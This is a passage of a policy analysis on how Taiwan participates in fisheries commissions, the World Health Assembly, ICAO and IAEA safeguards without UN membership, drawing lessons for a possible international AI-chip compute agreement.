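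The older fisheries treaties made no provision for Taiwan. The 1966 convention on Atlantic tuna, for example, was open only to governments that belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies.

The solution began with one sentence in the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which sets general rules for fish that move between national waters and the high seas. In the text published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Article 1(2) lets certain self-governing territories and international organisations become parties, and the agreement then counts them as "States Parties". Article 1(3) applies the agreement, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". It does not name Taiwan or mention fishing entities becoming parties. Like the WTO's older category of separate customs territory, the fishing entity category depends on what a government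 controls, regardless of its legal status.

Article 1(3) probably did not oblige Taiwan to do anything, because Taiwan had not consented to it. Its main effect was to give later negotiators a term they could use. In the doctoral thesis *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, Chen (2014) describes the agreement as creating a door through which fishing entities could enter separate regional commissions.

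### How the Pacific convention works

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) was the first large test. Taiwan took part in the negotiations as "Chinese Taipei". The conference adopted the convention in Honolulu on 4 September 2000 by 19 votes to 2. Japan and South Korea voted against it, and the PRC, France and Tonga abstained.

States could sign the convention from the next day. Taiwan instead signed a separate one-page document, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000). The only other signature line was for the conference's chairman, so no government had to sign anything with Taipei. The conference invited Chinese Taipei "as a fishing entity", and Chinese Taipei declared that it intended to accept "the regime established by the Convention" once it had met its domestic legal requirements. The word "regime" let Taiwan accept all the rules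 without using the language states use to consent to a treaty.

Under Annex I of WCPFC's *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, a fishing entity whose boats work in the area can agree to be bound by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, the government of New Zealand. The instrument takes effect after 30 days. Taiwan could not deliver one until the convention was in force, and its consent did not count towards bringing it into force. That required ratification by at least three states north of the 20th parallel and seven south of it, with a fallback if the northern states were slow to ratify.

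The convention entered into force in June 2004. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks* records that Chinese Taipei sent its notice on 2 November. The notice took effect 30 days later, a week before the commission first met, so Taiwan attended with the members. Japan and the United States had not yet joined and had to attend as observers.

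A fishing entity takes part in the commission's work, "including decision-making", and must comply with the same obligations as the parties. The convention's references to members of the commission include fishing entities, so Taiwan can propose amendments. It can also block them, because the commission adopts amendments by consensus. Changes to the annexes also require consensus, so the other members apparently could not rewrite Annex I over Taiwan's objection. Taiwan may withdraw on a year's notice, as a state may.

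Annex I also allows Taiwan to take part without another state's authorisation. Guam, French Polynesia and five other territories take part under a different article, which requires authorisation from the state responsible for their foreign affairs. If Taiwan had joined under that article, Beijing would have claimed the right to authorise it.

The convention does keep some powers for the contracting parties, which in practice means the states and the European Union. Only they can:

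- supply the chairman and vice-chairman;
- choose the headquarters and appoint the executive director;
- invite further states to join;
- bring an amendment into force by ratifying it.

At the first session the commission elected a PRC official as vice-chairman, a post no Taiwanese official could have held. But the powers Taiwan lacks concern the organisation itself. Taiwan has a full say on catch limits, inspections and reporting, which directly affect its fleet.

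For most members, the convention uses the dispute procedures of the 1995 agreement, which rely heavily on courts and tribunals designed for states, so disputes involving a fishing entity have a separate procedure. If talks fail, either side can demand final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that administers such cases. Since the PRC is a party to the convention, Taipei could in theory force Beijing into arbitration over tuna. In return, Annex I ends with a clause that its provisions on participation are "solely for the purposes of this Convention", which makes it harder for Taipei to cite them elsewhere.

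The arrangement is still in place at WCPFC, which describes its 26 members as "25 countries and one fishing entity". A newer commission for the North Pacific adopted much the same terms after negotiations that included the PRC. Taiwan can vote there but cannot chair the commission, an official told the Taipei Times in 2013.

### The eastern Pacific, southern bluefin and Atlantic commissions

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which covers the eastern Pacific, gives Taiwan a slightly better title. Its Antigua Convention, as published by the University of Oregon, defines "Members of the Commission" as the parties and any fishing entity that has formally committed to comply. Taiwan is therefore a member, although not a party. The convention also defines consensus as a decision taken without a vote and without any stated objection, so Taiwan can block any decision that requires consensus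 by stating an objection.

The convention of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) dates from 1993, before the term "fishing entity" existed in treaty law. Without amending the text, its members created an "Extended Commission", made up of themselves and any fishing entity they admitted, and gave it the practical work of setting quotas. The original commission adopts the results unless it decides otherwise. According to Taiwan's own report to the CCSBT, it joined the extended body in 2002 and accepted a limit of 1,140 tonnes a year. Its name there is the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan", which Beijing would be unlikely to accept, but the PRC is not a member. This method needs no ratifications, so it is probably the quickest way to add Taiwan to an existing treaty, although the states can in principle overrule the extended body.

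Taiwan's position is weakest in the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), where it is a "cooperating" non-member that is expected to follow the rules but has no vote. When Taiwan tried to submit a proposal at a meeting in Morocco in 2000, the PRC objected that only members could do so. The secretariat later circulated Taiwan's proposals as "information papers".

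In November 2019, after seven years of negotiation, ICCAT's members agreed on a protocol that would let a fishing entity take part in decisions and object to recommendations as members do (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas*, 2023). The chair and the seats on ICCAT's council would remain with the contracting parties. Arbitration would require both sides' agreement, so Taipei could not force Beijing into it, though it can under the Pacific convention.

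The protocol admits only the fishing entity that had cooperating status by 10 July 2013, which means Taiwan, and expressly excludes later applicants. This reassured governments worried that other disputed territories might use the same clause. States deposit their papers with the director-general of FAO, a UN official who would have trouble accepting anything from Taipei, so Taiwan would instead give its commitment to ICCAT's executive secretary, who would pass notices in both directions.

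These amendments are still not in force because three-quarters of the more than fifty contracting parties must accept them. In mid-2026, the ICCAT website listed seven acceptances, including those of the European Union, Japan and Britain, plus three new parties that count as having accepted when they joined. That leaves the protocol about thirty acceptances short. ICCAT (2025), a paper for the November 2025 meeting, observed that many more of the same governments had already ratified a newer UN treaty on high-seas biodiversity.

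Taiwan may not be the cause of the delay. Neither the PRC nor the United States, which supports Taiwan's participation, is on the list. The protocol also extends ICCAT's powers to sharks and rays, which is another possible reason for the delay. Taiwan is still waiting for the protocol to take effect. In ICCAT's *Statement of Chinese Taipei on the Convention Amendment* (2019), its delegation said it had already cooperated from outside for more than twenty years and hoped the changes would take effect as soon as possible.

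### The Indian Ocean, under a UN agency

Taiwan's boats also fish for tuna in the Indian Ocean, but the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) does not admit Taiwan in any capacity. This is because IOTC operates within FAO, whose membership rules follow the UN's, while the Pacific and Atlantic commissions have free-standing conventions. Taiwan applied for membership in 1999 and for cooperating status in 2002, without success. When the commission wanted to limit Taiwan's bigeye tuna catch in 2005, it could only "request" that "Taiwan Province of China" keep to 35,000 tonnes a year.

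Taiwan's position in the IOTC has changed little more than twenty years later. IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026), on a meeting held in the Maldives in May, lists 29 contracting parties, including the PRC, and two cooperating non-parties, Liberia and Panama. Taiwan is not among them, nor among the countries that sent observers. But the list of participants includes seven "invited experts" without giving their countries. Two have e-mail addresses at Taiwan's Fisheries Agency, and others have addresses at a Taiwanese university, a fisheries body and the tuna industry's association.

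Taiwan's lack of membership in the commission has practical consequences for its fishing fleet. The May session adopted new interim catch limits for yellowfin tuna and swordfish, and Taiwan had no vote on either. At the same meeting, India asked the commission to remove 23 Indian vessels from its list of boats involved in illegal fishing. India obtained a secret ballot on the request, which Taiwan could not have asked for on behalf of its own boats. The vote was nine to nine with four abstentions, short of the two-thirds India needed.

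Access as an expert is also insecure. The commission has now told heads of delegation to vet everyone who registers for its meetings, and it is unclear how this will work for experts who belong to no delegation. IOTC gets some of Taiwan's knowledge but no formal commitment from Taipei to enforce the commission's rules.

### Overfishing, a quota cut and scrapped boats

Taiwan's record shows that other governments can penalize a fishing entity for breaking the rules. In the best-documented case, from the Atlantic, ICCAT formally identified Taiwan as a problem in 2004 because of its "excessive catches and laundering activities" in the bigeye tuna fishery. Laundering here means disguising where fish were caught or which boat caught them. A year later the members concluded that Taipei had done too little to stop these practices.

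ICCAT (2005) cut Taiwan's bigeye limit for 2006 to 4,600 tonnes. This was almost 70% below the previous quota, which was 14,900 tonnes according to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Sixty boats fishing for albacore could keep up to 1,300 tonnes of bigeye between them if they caught it by accident. Only 15 boats could fish for bigeye deliberately, with 220 tonnes each. ICCAT required Taiwan to remove all its other large boats from the register of those authorised to fish in the Atlantic.

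The 15 boats had to carry observers throughout, report their catches daily and go home when they reached their quota. They could not transfer fish to other ships at sea. Every three months they had to call at Cape Town or Las Palmas, where Taiwanese officers and local officials would jointly inspect them. Taipei also had to scrap 160 large vessels by the end of 2006, 40 more than it had already promised, and investigate the laundering of the previous three years. If it failed, ICCAT's members would consider restricting trade in its fish.

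Taiwan did most of what they asked. The cable, from December 2006, reports that Taiwan had recalled 34 boats from the Atlantic and dismantled 160, and that ICCAT had restored its full quota of 14,900 tonnes in November. Taiwanese officials gave the Americans this account and credited them with helping to broker the deal, so their account is not neutral. But ICCAT's own decision, ICCAT (2006), similarly recognised "with satisfaction" that Chinese Taipei had met the conditions.

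Taiwan was not a party to the ICCAT convention at the time and had no vote in the commission. The government complied because Taiwan's boats needed the quota and its exporters needed foreign buyers, above all in Japan. The episode is good evidence that Taipei can carry out demanding international obligations, including ones that hurt an important industry, but weaker evidence that it will do so without pressure.

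Other cases fit this pattern. According to another cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* series, Japan proposed sanctions on Taiwan's western Pacific fleet as well in December 2005, but Taiwan avoided them. Taiwan exceeded its 2004 limit for southern bluefin tuna by 158 tonnes, and its 2005 limit fell by the same amount, to 982 tonnes. In 2015 the European Union formally warned Taiwan that it was doing too little against illegal fishing. It lifted the warning in 2019, after Taiwan tightened its laws.

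### Why Beijing tolerated the category

Beijing's reasons for accepting the arrangement must be inferred mainly from its terms. The wording favored Beijing in three ways: "fishing entity" describes Taiwan's government by its fishing fleet, "Chinese Taipei" was already in use elsewhere, and the Pacific convention limits the arrangement to the convention's purposes. Because only contracting parties hold the senior offices, Beijing can also point to a difference in rank between itself and Taipei.

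The PRC had a practical interest too. It was building up its own tuna fleet, which would have suffered if Taiwan's much larger one had ignored the limits. Keeping Taiwan out would also have let other governments argue that, if Taiwan's boats were Chinese, Beijing should make them comply, which it had no means of doing.

Beijing could not easily have stopped the Pacific convention. The conference adopted it by a vote, and the PRC's abstention did not change the result. If Beijing had then refused to join because of Taiwan, it would have given up its own say over the fishery. In the Indian Ocean, by contrast, FAO's rules kept Taiwan out, so Beijing had no need to compromise. Beijing's tolerance of Taiwan's participation therefore seems to depend as much on who controls admission as on what Taiwan is called.

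The question of territory was also easier to avoid in fishing, because the boats worked on the high seas and the toughest inspections ICCAT ordered took place in South Africa and Spain. If chipmaking had a similar category, foreign inspectors would have to enter factories on the island itself, at the invitation of a government that Beijing does not recognise.

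## Revocable observer status at the World Health Assembly and ICAO

Taiwan has a standing place in the Pacific tuna commission because the commission's convention provides one. At the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), both UN agencies, Taiwan has attended assemblies since 1971 only when invited. The WHO invited it eight years in a row and then stopped, and ICAO invited it once.

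### Observers, guests and experts

Members of the WHO and ICAO can vote and attend every assembly by right. Observers may attend and usually speak, but they cannot vote and have no secure right to return. A guest's position is weaker because the invitation is a courtesy from one official for one meeting. In expert contact, the secretariat invites individual specialists to a technical meeting or exchanges information with a health ministry, without granting a seat.

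The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, meets every May in Geneva and has several kinds of observer. American diplomats in Taipei compared them in a cable published by WikiLeaks (2009). They expected Taiwan to attend simply as an "Observer", a category it would share with the Order of Malta and two Red Cross groups. They presumed that Beijing would object to the other two categories, one for non-member states and one for those invited under an assembly resolution. The status easiest for Beijing to accept depended on a letter from the WHO's director-general.

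### Eight invitations to Geneva

Beijing had a say in Taiwan's dealings with the WHO before any of these invitations. In May 2005, just after the assembly rejected Taiwan's bid for observer status for the ninth year in a row, China's health minister announced an understanding with the WHO secretariat. According to China Daily's *Beijing okays technical cooperation between WHO and Taiwan* (2005), the understanding allowed the WHO to invite Taiwanese experts to technical activities and send experts to the island. The minister called it "a big gift to our Taiwan compatriots", though nobody had told the authorities in Taipei in advance.

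The text is confidential, so descriptions of it are second-hand. According to the Taipei Times, a KMT spokesman who had obtained the contents from Beijing said that Taiwan's experts would attend as individuals. A year later, McKee gave a less favorable account in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The Taipei Times quoted him as saying that the Chinese delegation in Geneva had to clear all contacts at least five weeks before a meeting.

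Ma Ying-jeou became president in May 2008 and worked to improve relations with Beijing. In April 2009 the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, faxed Taiwan's health minister an invitation for "the Department of Health, Chinese Taipei" to attend the World Health Assembly as an observer. Ma partly credited the goodwill of the "mainland authorities". His deputy foreign minister said there were no secret deals or conditions, but would not describe the talks. William Lai, then an opposition legislator and now Taiwan's president, said his party suspected an agreement under which the WHO would review Taiwan's status every year, according to the Taipei Times.

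There had probably been a deal of some kind. Brookings' *Taiwan in the World Health Assembly* (2009) attributes Chan's fax to a bilateral understanding that had been under negotiation for months, and warns that it did not yet offer an easily repeated precedent. Each invitation covered a single assembly, so Taiwan needed a new one every year.

In May 2011 a leak revealed that the WHO used a different name for Taiwan internally. Focus Taiwan (2011) reported that an opposition legislator had obtained a September 2010 memo from Chan's office to the WHO's regional directors and other senior staff. The memo was about how to apply the International Health Regulations, the rules for reporting outbreaks, to "the Taiwan Province of China". In a letter printed by the Taipei Times (2011), Taiwan's health department protested against the memo's procedures and its "erroneous terminology of political nature".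 Taiwan's delegates had attended the assembly as "Chinese Taipei" four months before the memo, so the agreed name evidently did not extend to the secretariat's internal paperwork.

Chan's last invitation to Taiwan, dated 6 May 2016, had new conditions in its wording. *世界衛生大會邀請函全文* ("Full text of the World Health Assembly invitation") (戴, 2016) reproduces the letter, which cites Resolution 2758 and the assembly's own 1972 resolution on China's seat, and invites Taiwan "in line with the One-China principle as reflected therein". The 2009 invitation, as the Taipei Times quoted it, had no such language.

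Taiwan's voters had by then elected Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects Beijing's one-China principle. She was to take office on 20 May, three days before the assembly opened. But registration closed on 9 May, so Taipei had one weekend to decide whether to accept wording that the next government would inherit. Tsai's team announced that its incoming health minister would attend.

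Taiwan has not been invited since. A WHO official, Timothy Armstrong, attributed the lack of an invitation one year to the absence of a "cross-strait understanding". Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected that description as inaccurate in *Republic of China (Taiwan) rejects WHO characterization of its participation*. Taiwan's diplomatic partners now propose an invitation each year, and the assembly declines to discuss it. In 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the members unanimously agreed to postpone the question until later in the year, according to the Taipei Times.

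The latest attempt to have Taiwan invited to the World Health Assembly failed on 18 May 2026. Palau and Paraguay spoke in favour, China and Pakistan spoke against, and the assembly's president left the item off the agenda (Focus Taiwan, *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*). China's delegate said Beijing did not agree to Taiwan's participation "in any form" (Reuters, *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly*, 2026). In September, *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」？* ("Did China write its friends' arguments for keeping Taiwan out?") (胡, 2026) described what appeared to be internal Chinese diplomatic documents, which suggested that Beijing had begun organising support weeks before the assembly opened. Nobody has established that the documents are genuine, but Beijing openly says that many governments backed it, for example by writing to the director-general.

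### A guest in Montreal

ICAO sets the technical standards for international flights, and its assembly meets every three years in Montreal. In 2013 the United States wanted Taiwan to attend as an observer. Beijing opposed this and suggested "guest" instead, according to Taiwan's foreign minister at the time. The president of ICAO's council, Roberto Kobeh González, told Taiwanese reporters that he had invited Taiwan at the Chinese government's suggestion.

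Kobeh González's letter invited "experts or officials of your Administration as my guests", as quoted by the Taipei Times. The delegates came from Taiwan's civil aviation authority and wore badges reading "Guest" and "Chinese Taipei CAA". Lin Chia-lung, then an opposition legislator and now foreign minister, objected that Kobeh González had in effect told the world that invitations to Taiwan had to go through China. The foreign minister at the time replied that the arrangement was "not an established model" for other organisations and that Taiwan would keep seeking observer status at ICAO, according to the Taipei Times.

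Three years later, ICAO did not invite Taiwan. Its spokesman said that it followed the UN's "One China" policy and that "there are no such arrangements for this one", according to *Sorry, you're not invited*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. ICAO had presumably followed the same policy in 2013, so only the arrangements for Taiwan's attendance had changed.

Taiwan asked only to attend the September 2025 assembly as a guest again, the Taipei Times reported. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the opening session that there was "no room for politics on this question". China's delegate answered that there was only one China in the world. Taiwan sent a team to Montreal anyway to meet friendly delegations outside the assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should be part of ICAO, U.S. transport secretary tells assembly* (2025). ICAO does admit participants that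 are not members, and its *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026) record that 67 observer delegations had registered by the first day. Taiwan's next chance to attend is in 2028, fifteen years after its only visit.

### Elections in Taipei and approval in Beijing

Taiwanese and American critics say that the invitations depended on how well Taipei got on with Beijing. The dates largely support them.

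| Taiwan's president | World Health Assembly | ICAO assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Teng-hui (KMT), to May 2000 | Bids from 1997, all unsuccessful | Absent |
| Chen Shui-bian (DPP), May 2000 to May 2008 | Bids every year, all unsuccessful | Absent |
| Ma Ying-jeou (KMT), May 2008 to May 2016 | Observer from 2009 | Absent in 2010, guest in 2013 |
| Tsai Ing-wen (DPP), May 2016 to May 2024 | Observer in 2016 on an invitation sent before she took office, then absent | Absent |
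| Lai Ching-te (William Lai, DPP), since May 2024 | Absent | Absent in 2025 |

Taiwan seems to have needed a president whom Beijing trusted to get an invitation, but having one did not guarantee it. Lee won no invitation because his relations with Beijing were poor, even though he belonged to the KMT, so the party in power does not explain everything. Ma had good relations with Beijing but still waited five years for an invitation from ICAO.

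Beijing's own explanation for excluding Taiwan is similar to its critics'. When ICAO turned Taiwan away in September 2016, a foreign ministry spokesman said that only sovereign states had the right to take part in UN bodies. On the same day, according to China Daily's *Prerequisite for Taiwan to participate in int'l activity* (2016), Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office blamed Tsai's refusal to recognise the 1992 Consensus, an understanding about "one China" that Ma had accepted. The first reason would have excluded Taiwan in 2013 as well, but the second is consistent with ICAO admitting Taiwan that year under Ma and turning it away under Tsai.

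China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the second reason more fully in May 2026, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026). The ministry said that without the central government's approval, Taiwan has "no basis, reason or right" to attend, and that the DPP's conduct has removed the "political foundation" for it. In Beijing's view, then, Taiwan had only permission to attend, not a status of its own, and Beijing gave that permission for political reasons and later withdrew it.

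The WHO describes the same events as a matter of procedure. Its principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, told reporters in May 2020 that directors-general invite observers only when member states clearly support it. He said member states had supported inviting Taiwan from 2009 to 2016 because "a diplomatically agreeable solution had been found", but their views now diverged and the director-general had "no mandate" (WHO (2020)). Taipei replied that precedent allowed either an assembly resolution or an invitation from the director-general (Tang and Lim (2020), *Taiwan decries WHO's statement of 'no mandate' for invitation*). The China Collection's *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly* adds that neither the WHO nor Beijing had called Taiwan's attendance in those eight years a breach of the resolutions on China's seat.

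Taipei has the stronger argument on precedent. Solomon himself gave examples of directors-general inviting observers, beginning with the Holy See in 1949. He was also describing how officials behave when a powerful member objects, and he was surely right about that. A compute agreement that let the head of its secretariat decide whom to invite would put that person in the same position.

### What exclusion cost in health and aviation

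The best-known dispute concerns an email that Taiwan's disease-control agency sent to the WHO on 31 December 2019 about at least seven cases of "atypical pneumonia" in Wuhan. The agency wrote that the local authorities did not believe the illness was SARS, but were still examining samples and had isolated the patients. It asked the WHO for any relevant information. Taiwan later argued that "atypical pneumonia" commonly meant SARS, which spreads between people, and that the WHO had failed to take the message seriously.

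The WHO replied at a briefing transcribed in Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Press Conference Transcript May 4* (2020). Solomon read out the email and called it a request for information. He said the WHO had already seen the same news reports and had received similar questions from others that day. His colleague Michael Ryan added that atypical pneumonia was extremely common and usually had other causes. The email's text supports the WHO on the narrow point that it never said the disease was spreading between people, though a doctor might have inferred this from its mention that patients had been isolated.

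In any case, the email is poor evidence about observer status. Taiwan sent it more than three years after last attending the assembly, through the electronic system linking national contact points under the International Health Regulations. Other contacts continued too. Solomon said Taiwanese experts had joined eight expert meetings and six informal ones in 2019, and several COVID-19 networks in 2020. In Health Policy Watch's *Taiwan the contested bone of global health diplomacy amid pandemic mayhem*, Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former chief lawyer, called the agency "probably the only organization in the UN system that has contacts with Taiwan".

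Even when Taiwan had its seat in Geneva, from 2009 to 2016, it had "very limited access" to WHO technical briefings and activities, according to the World Medical Association, which supports Taiwan's participation (WMA). A more persuasive complaint is that Beijing controls who goes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites its approval of 18 Taiwanese experts in the year to May 2026 as proof that the channels are open. Those approvals also show that a Taiwanese vaccine specialist may need permission from a government that has no authority over Taiwan's hospitals. The ministry calls the alleged gap in disease control a "politically-driven lie" and says that Taiwan can promptly receive and report information about emergencies. The 2019 email supports the part of that claim about reporting.

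Taiwan is not a member of ICAO, though its controllers manage the Taipei Flight Information Region, a block of airspace that handles more than a million flights a year. In 2013 the head of its aviation authority, Jean Shen, said that as a non-member Taiwan had difficulty getting ICAO's material on matters such as air safety. An ICAO consultant had told reporters that Taiwan's own data should reach the agency through China. Shen denied that the data went through China and said her authority published it on its website.

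Flights continued under this arrangement, so Taiwan must have received the essential information. Its lack of a voice at ICAO may matter more. In 2025 Beijing extended a flight route in the Taiwan Strait without Taipei's agreement, and American lawmakers asked ICAO to oppose the change, according to the Taipei Times. Taiwan's controllers work next to that route, but Taiwan could not make its case to ICAO's assembly.

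### Renewal as a source of leverage

When an invitation expires, whoever can block the next one can ask for something in return. Lee Kun-tse, a Taiwanese legislator, complained in 2016 that ICAO's practice let China "elicit whatever it wishes from Taiwan every time" (Taipei Times' *Ministry regrets lack of ICAO invitation*). The WHO's invitation letter that year is a good example. Taiwan had attended the World Health Assembly for seven years, and to attend an eighth time it had to accept an invitation that referred to the one-China principle, with a weekend to decide.

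Under a compute agreement, a lapse in Taiwan's observer status would also hurt other governments. If Taiwan lost its seat after an election, it would miss the meetings where members changed the rules for tracking chips, and Taipei would have less reason to carry out rules made without it. The WHO's experience suggests keeping inspection separate from attendance. Its contact point in Taiwan outlasted the observer seat, and inspectors in Taiwan's fabs could similarly work under a separate agreement with its own duration and notice period.

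Taiwan's observer seat could be made more secure without full membership. In a body that decides by consensus, as the council in the MIRI draft would, Beijing could block a yearly invitation by objecting each time. If the text instead named Taiwan as a standing observer and required consensus to remove it, Washington's support alone would be enough to keep it there. Taipei would then have to win agreement only once, but Beijing would probably resist such a clause because it would give up the case-by-case approval it has insisted on at the WHO.

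Taipei would also have leverage that it lacks in health and aviation, because the inspectors would need its cooperation. It could declare that its duty to report chip production lapses if it loses its seat. That would discourage Beijing from excluding it, but a dispute over the seat could then stop the count of new AI chips.

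## Nuclear safeguards in Taiwan without IAEA membership

The IAEA checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, the WHO or ICAO, but the IAEA has binding rights to inspect its nuclear sites. In 2019 the agency applied safeguards, its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, at 15 facilities in Taiwan (IAEA 2020). Inspections have continued even though Taiwan lost its IAEA seat, lost diplomatic relations with Washington and secretly worked on the means to make a bomb. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement for AI chips.

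### Three agreements and their dates

American officials were the first to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites. Under a 1955 agreement, the United States supplied nuclear equipment and material and could check that Taiwan used them only for peaceful purposes. Once the IAEA had developed its own inspection system, the two governments transferred the inspections to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 1955 | The United States and the ROC sign their nuclear cooperation agreement |
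| 21 September 1964 | The first trilateral agreement, published as INFCIRC/72, brings in the IAEA |
| 13 October 1969 | The IAEA and the ROC sign INFCIRC/133, on a Canadian research reactor |
| 23 February 1971 | The IAEA's Board of Governors approves the request for a new trilateral agreement |
| 25 October 1971 | The UN General Assembly adopts Resolution 2758 |
| 6 December 1971 | The three parties sign the new agreement, which takes effect at once |
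| 9 December 1971 | The Board recognises the PRC's government as China's only representative |
| 8 March 1972 | The IAEA circulates the new agreement as INFCIRC/158 |

Taiwan's trilateral safeguards arrangement began in 1964, but the agreement now in force, INFCIRC/158, dates from 1971. ("INFCIRC" stands for "information circular", the series in which the IAEA publishes such texts.) The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) shows that INFCIRC/158 replaced the 1964 agreement and took over its list of inspected items. The web page *IAEA*, from Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, confuses the two agreements and dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964.

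The ROC's representative signed that text in Vienna six weeks after Resolution 2758 and within a week before the Board recognised Beijing. If the signing had come after the Board's decision, the IAEA might have had to decide whether it could still sign anything with Taipei. The 1964 agreement would have remained in force in the meantime.

### What each participant must do

INFCIRC/158 gives the three participants different duties:

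- Taipei must not use anything on its inventory, the IAEA's list of covered items, for any military purpose. It must cooperate with inspectors, grant them legal immunities and report any plutonium or similar material it produces.
- Washington makes the same promise about a separate inventory, mainly of such material sent from Taiwan to the United States. It also suspends its own inspection rights over the items on Taipei's inventory.
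- The IAEA must apply safeguards to everything on the inventories and send both governments copies every year. When they notify it of a new item, it has 30 days to list the item or explain that it cannot yet inspect it.

The agreement covers equipment, facilities and material from the United States. If Taiwan uses uranium from another country in an American-supplied reactor, the agreement also covers that uranium and any plutonium it yields, as well as any building while it contains listed material. The two governments must report most shipments within two weeks of arrival, giving the quantity, the composition and the names of the sender and recipient. Taiwan cannot move a listed item to a new facility until the IAEA has accepted the facility for inspection.

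A compute agreement could use the same method, with a listed lithography machine bringing the whole fab under inspection. But a plant built entirely without listed equipment or material would fall outside the agreement.

If the Board finds that a government has broken the agreement, it must call on that government to remedy the breach immediately. If the government fails to do so within a reasonable time, the Board can use the penalties in the IAEA's statute, which include reporting the case to the UN Security Council and demanding the return of supplied material. The statute also allows the Board to suspend a member's rights, but this penalty cannot apply to Taiwan because it is no longer a member.

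Under the agreement, if the IAEA's Board decides for any reason that the agency cannot verify an item, the item comes off the inventory. Washington suspended its own inspection rights only for items on the inventory, so those rights then resume, and the IAEA may give Washington its information about the item. This fallback is useful for Taiwan, whose standing in an international body could change for political reasons.

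Any of the three parties can take an unresolved dispute to binding arbitration. If one refuses to choose an arbitrator, another can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so no party, including Taipei, can block a case by refusing to take part. The Board can require the parties to carry out its safeguards decisions while the arbitration continues.

The agreement lasts as long as the US–ROC cooperation agreement, or any agreement that supersedes it, but each party can leave on six months' notice. Even after a party leaves, plutonium and similar material produced in Taiwan under the agreement stays under safeguards until the IAEA releases it, so Taipei could not remove its most dangerous material from safeguards by withdrawing.

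### The separate agreement on the Canadian reactor

The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (INFCIRC/133, 1969) covers the Taiwan Research Reactor, which Taipei bought from a Canadian supplier and built in Taoyuan. It also covers the reactor's fuel, its heavy water (which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium) and any plutonium it produces. Only the IAEA and the ROC signed the agreement, but Canada could report its shipments directly to the IAEA, which could also question Canada about anything Taipei reported and so compare the two accounts.

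INFCIRC/133 gives the Board much the same powers over a violation as the trilateral agreement does, but it gives no other government inspection rights that revive if the IAEA stops inspecting. It has no notice period and ends only when the IAEA has ended safeguards on the reactor and on everything in the main part of the inventory. A two-party agreement with Taipei can therefore be harder to leave than a trilateral one, though it provides less backup if the inspectorate withdraws.

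### Why the inspectors stayed after 1971

The Board's resolution of December 1971 settled who represented China at the IAEA, but the agency's staff did not take it as cancelling the agreements with Taipei. According to an early 1972 report in the Wilson Center's archive, they concluded that the resolution did not exclude inspections in Taiwan, and they intended to treat the lack of any objection to the publication of INFCIRC/158 as consent to continue. The report describes the director general as generally in favour of breaking ties with Taiwan's representatives, but willing to wait to see whether governments' reactions forced the Board to debate the matter.

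According to a second report in the Wilson Center's archive, from April 1972, the United States, Canada and three senior IAEA officials wanted the inspections to continue. The officials were the agency's American deputy director general, its Japanese legal director and its inspector general, Rudolf Rometsch. The legal director said his government believed abandoning the inspections would endanger Japan's security. The Board wanted to consult Beijing. Canada, which had recognised the PRC in 1970, could approach Beijing directly, and in November 1972 its embassy there told the Chinese foreign ministry that the inspections needed to continue, according to the Wilson Center's list of the documents.

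Beijing could have protested, but it had no vote at the IAEA because it did not join until 1984. Its own safeguards agreement took effect only in September 1989, according to the IAEA's treaty list. Beijing also had good reason not to object, because ending the inspections would have left a hostile government in Taipei with an uninspected reactor that could produce plutonium.

### Taiwan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

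The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires its other parties to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The ROC signed it on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and deposited its ratification in Washington on 27 January 1970. The MIRI draft treats Taiwan as a non-party, but whether the ROC's signature and ratification still count has long been disputed.

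Taipei still considers itself bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1978, days before Washington switched recognition to Beijing, American officials drafted a confidential assurance for Taipei to give that it would remain bound, according to Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007), a collection of declassified documents. Washington also considers the authorities on Taiwan bound by the treaty. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with Taipei, made through the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, commits "the authorities they represent" to the treaty's aims.

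When Beijing joined the NPT in 1992, it declared that the ROC's signature and ratification in China's name had been illegal and void. Its argument has some force, because the ROC claimed to act for all of China. The treaty treats any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and the PRC had done so in 1964. Taiwan's duties as a territory without nuclear weapons make sense only if the island is treated separately from the mainland, which neither government accepted at the time.

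Other bodies describe Taiwan's status differently. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, calls Taiwan a member of the NPT. The official statistics are more precise. In a June 2026 summary of the IAEA's findings, Japan's nuclear regulator (2026) adds a note about Taiwan to the number of states under safeguards but not to the number of NPT parties.

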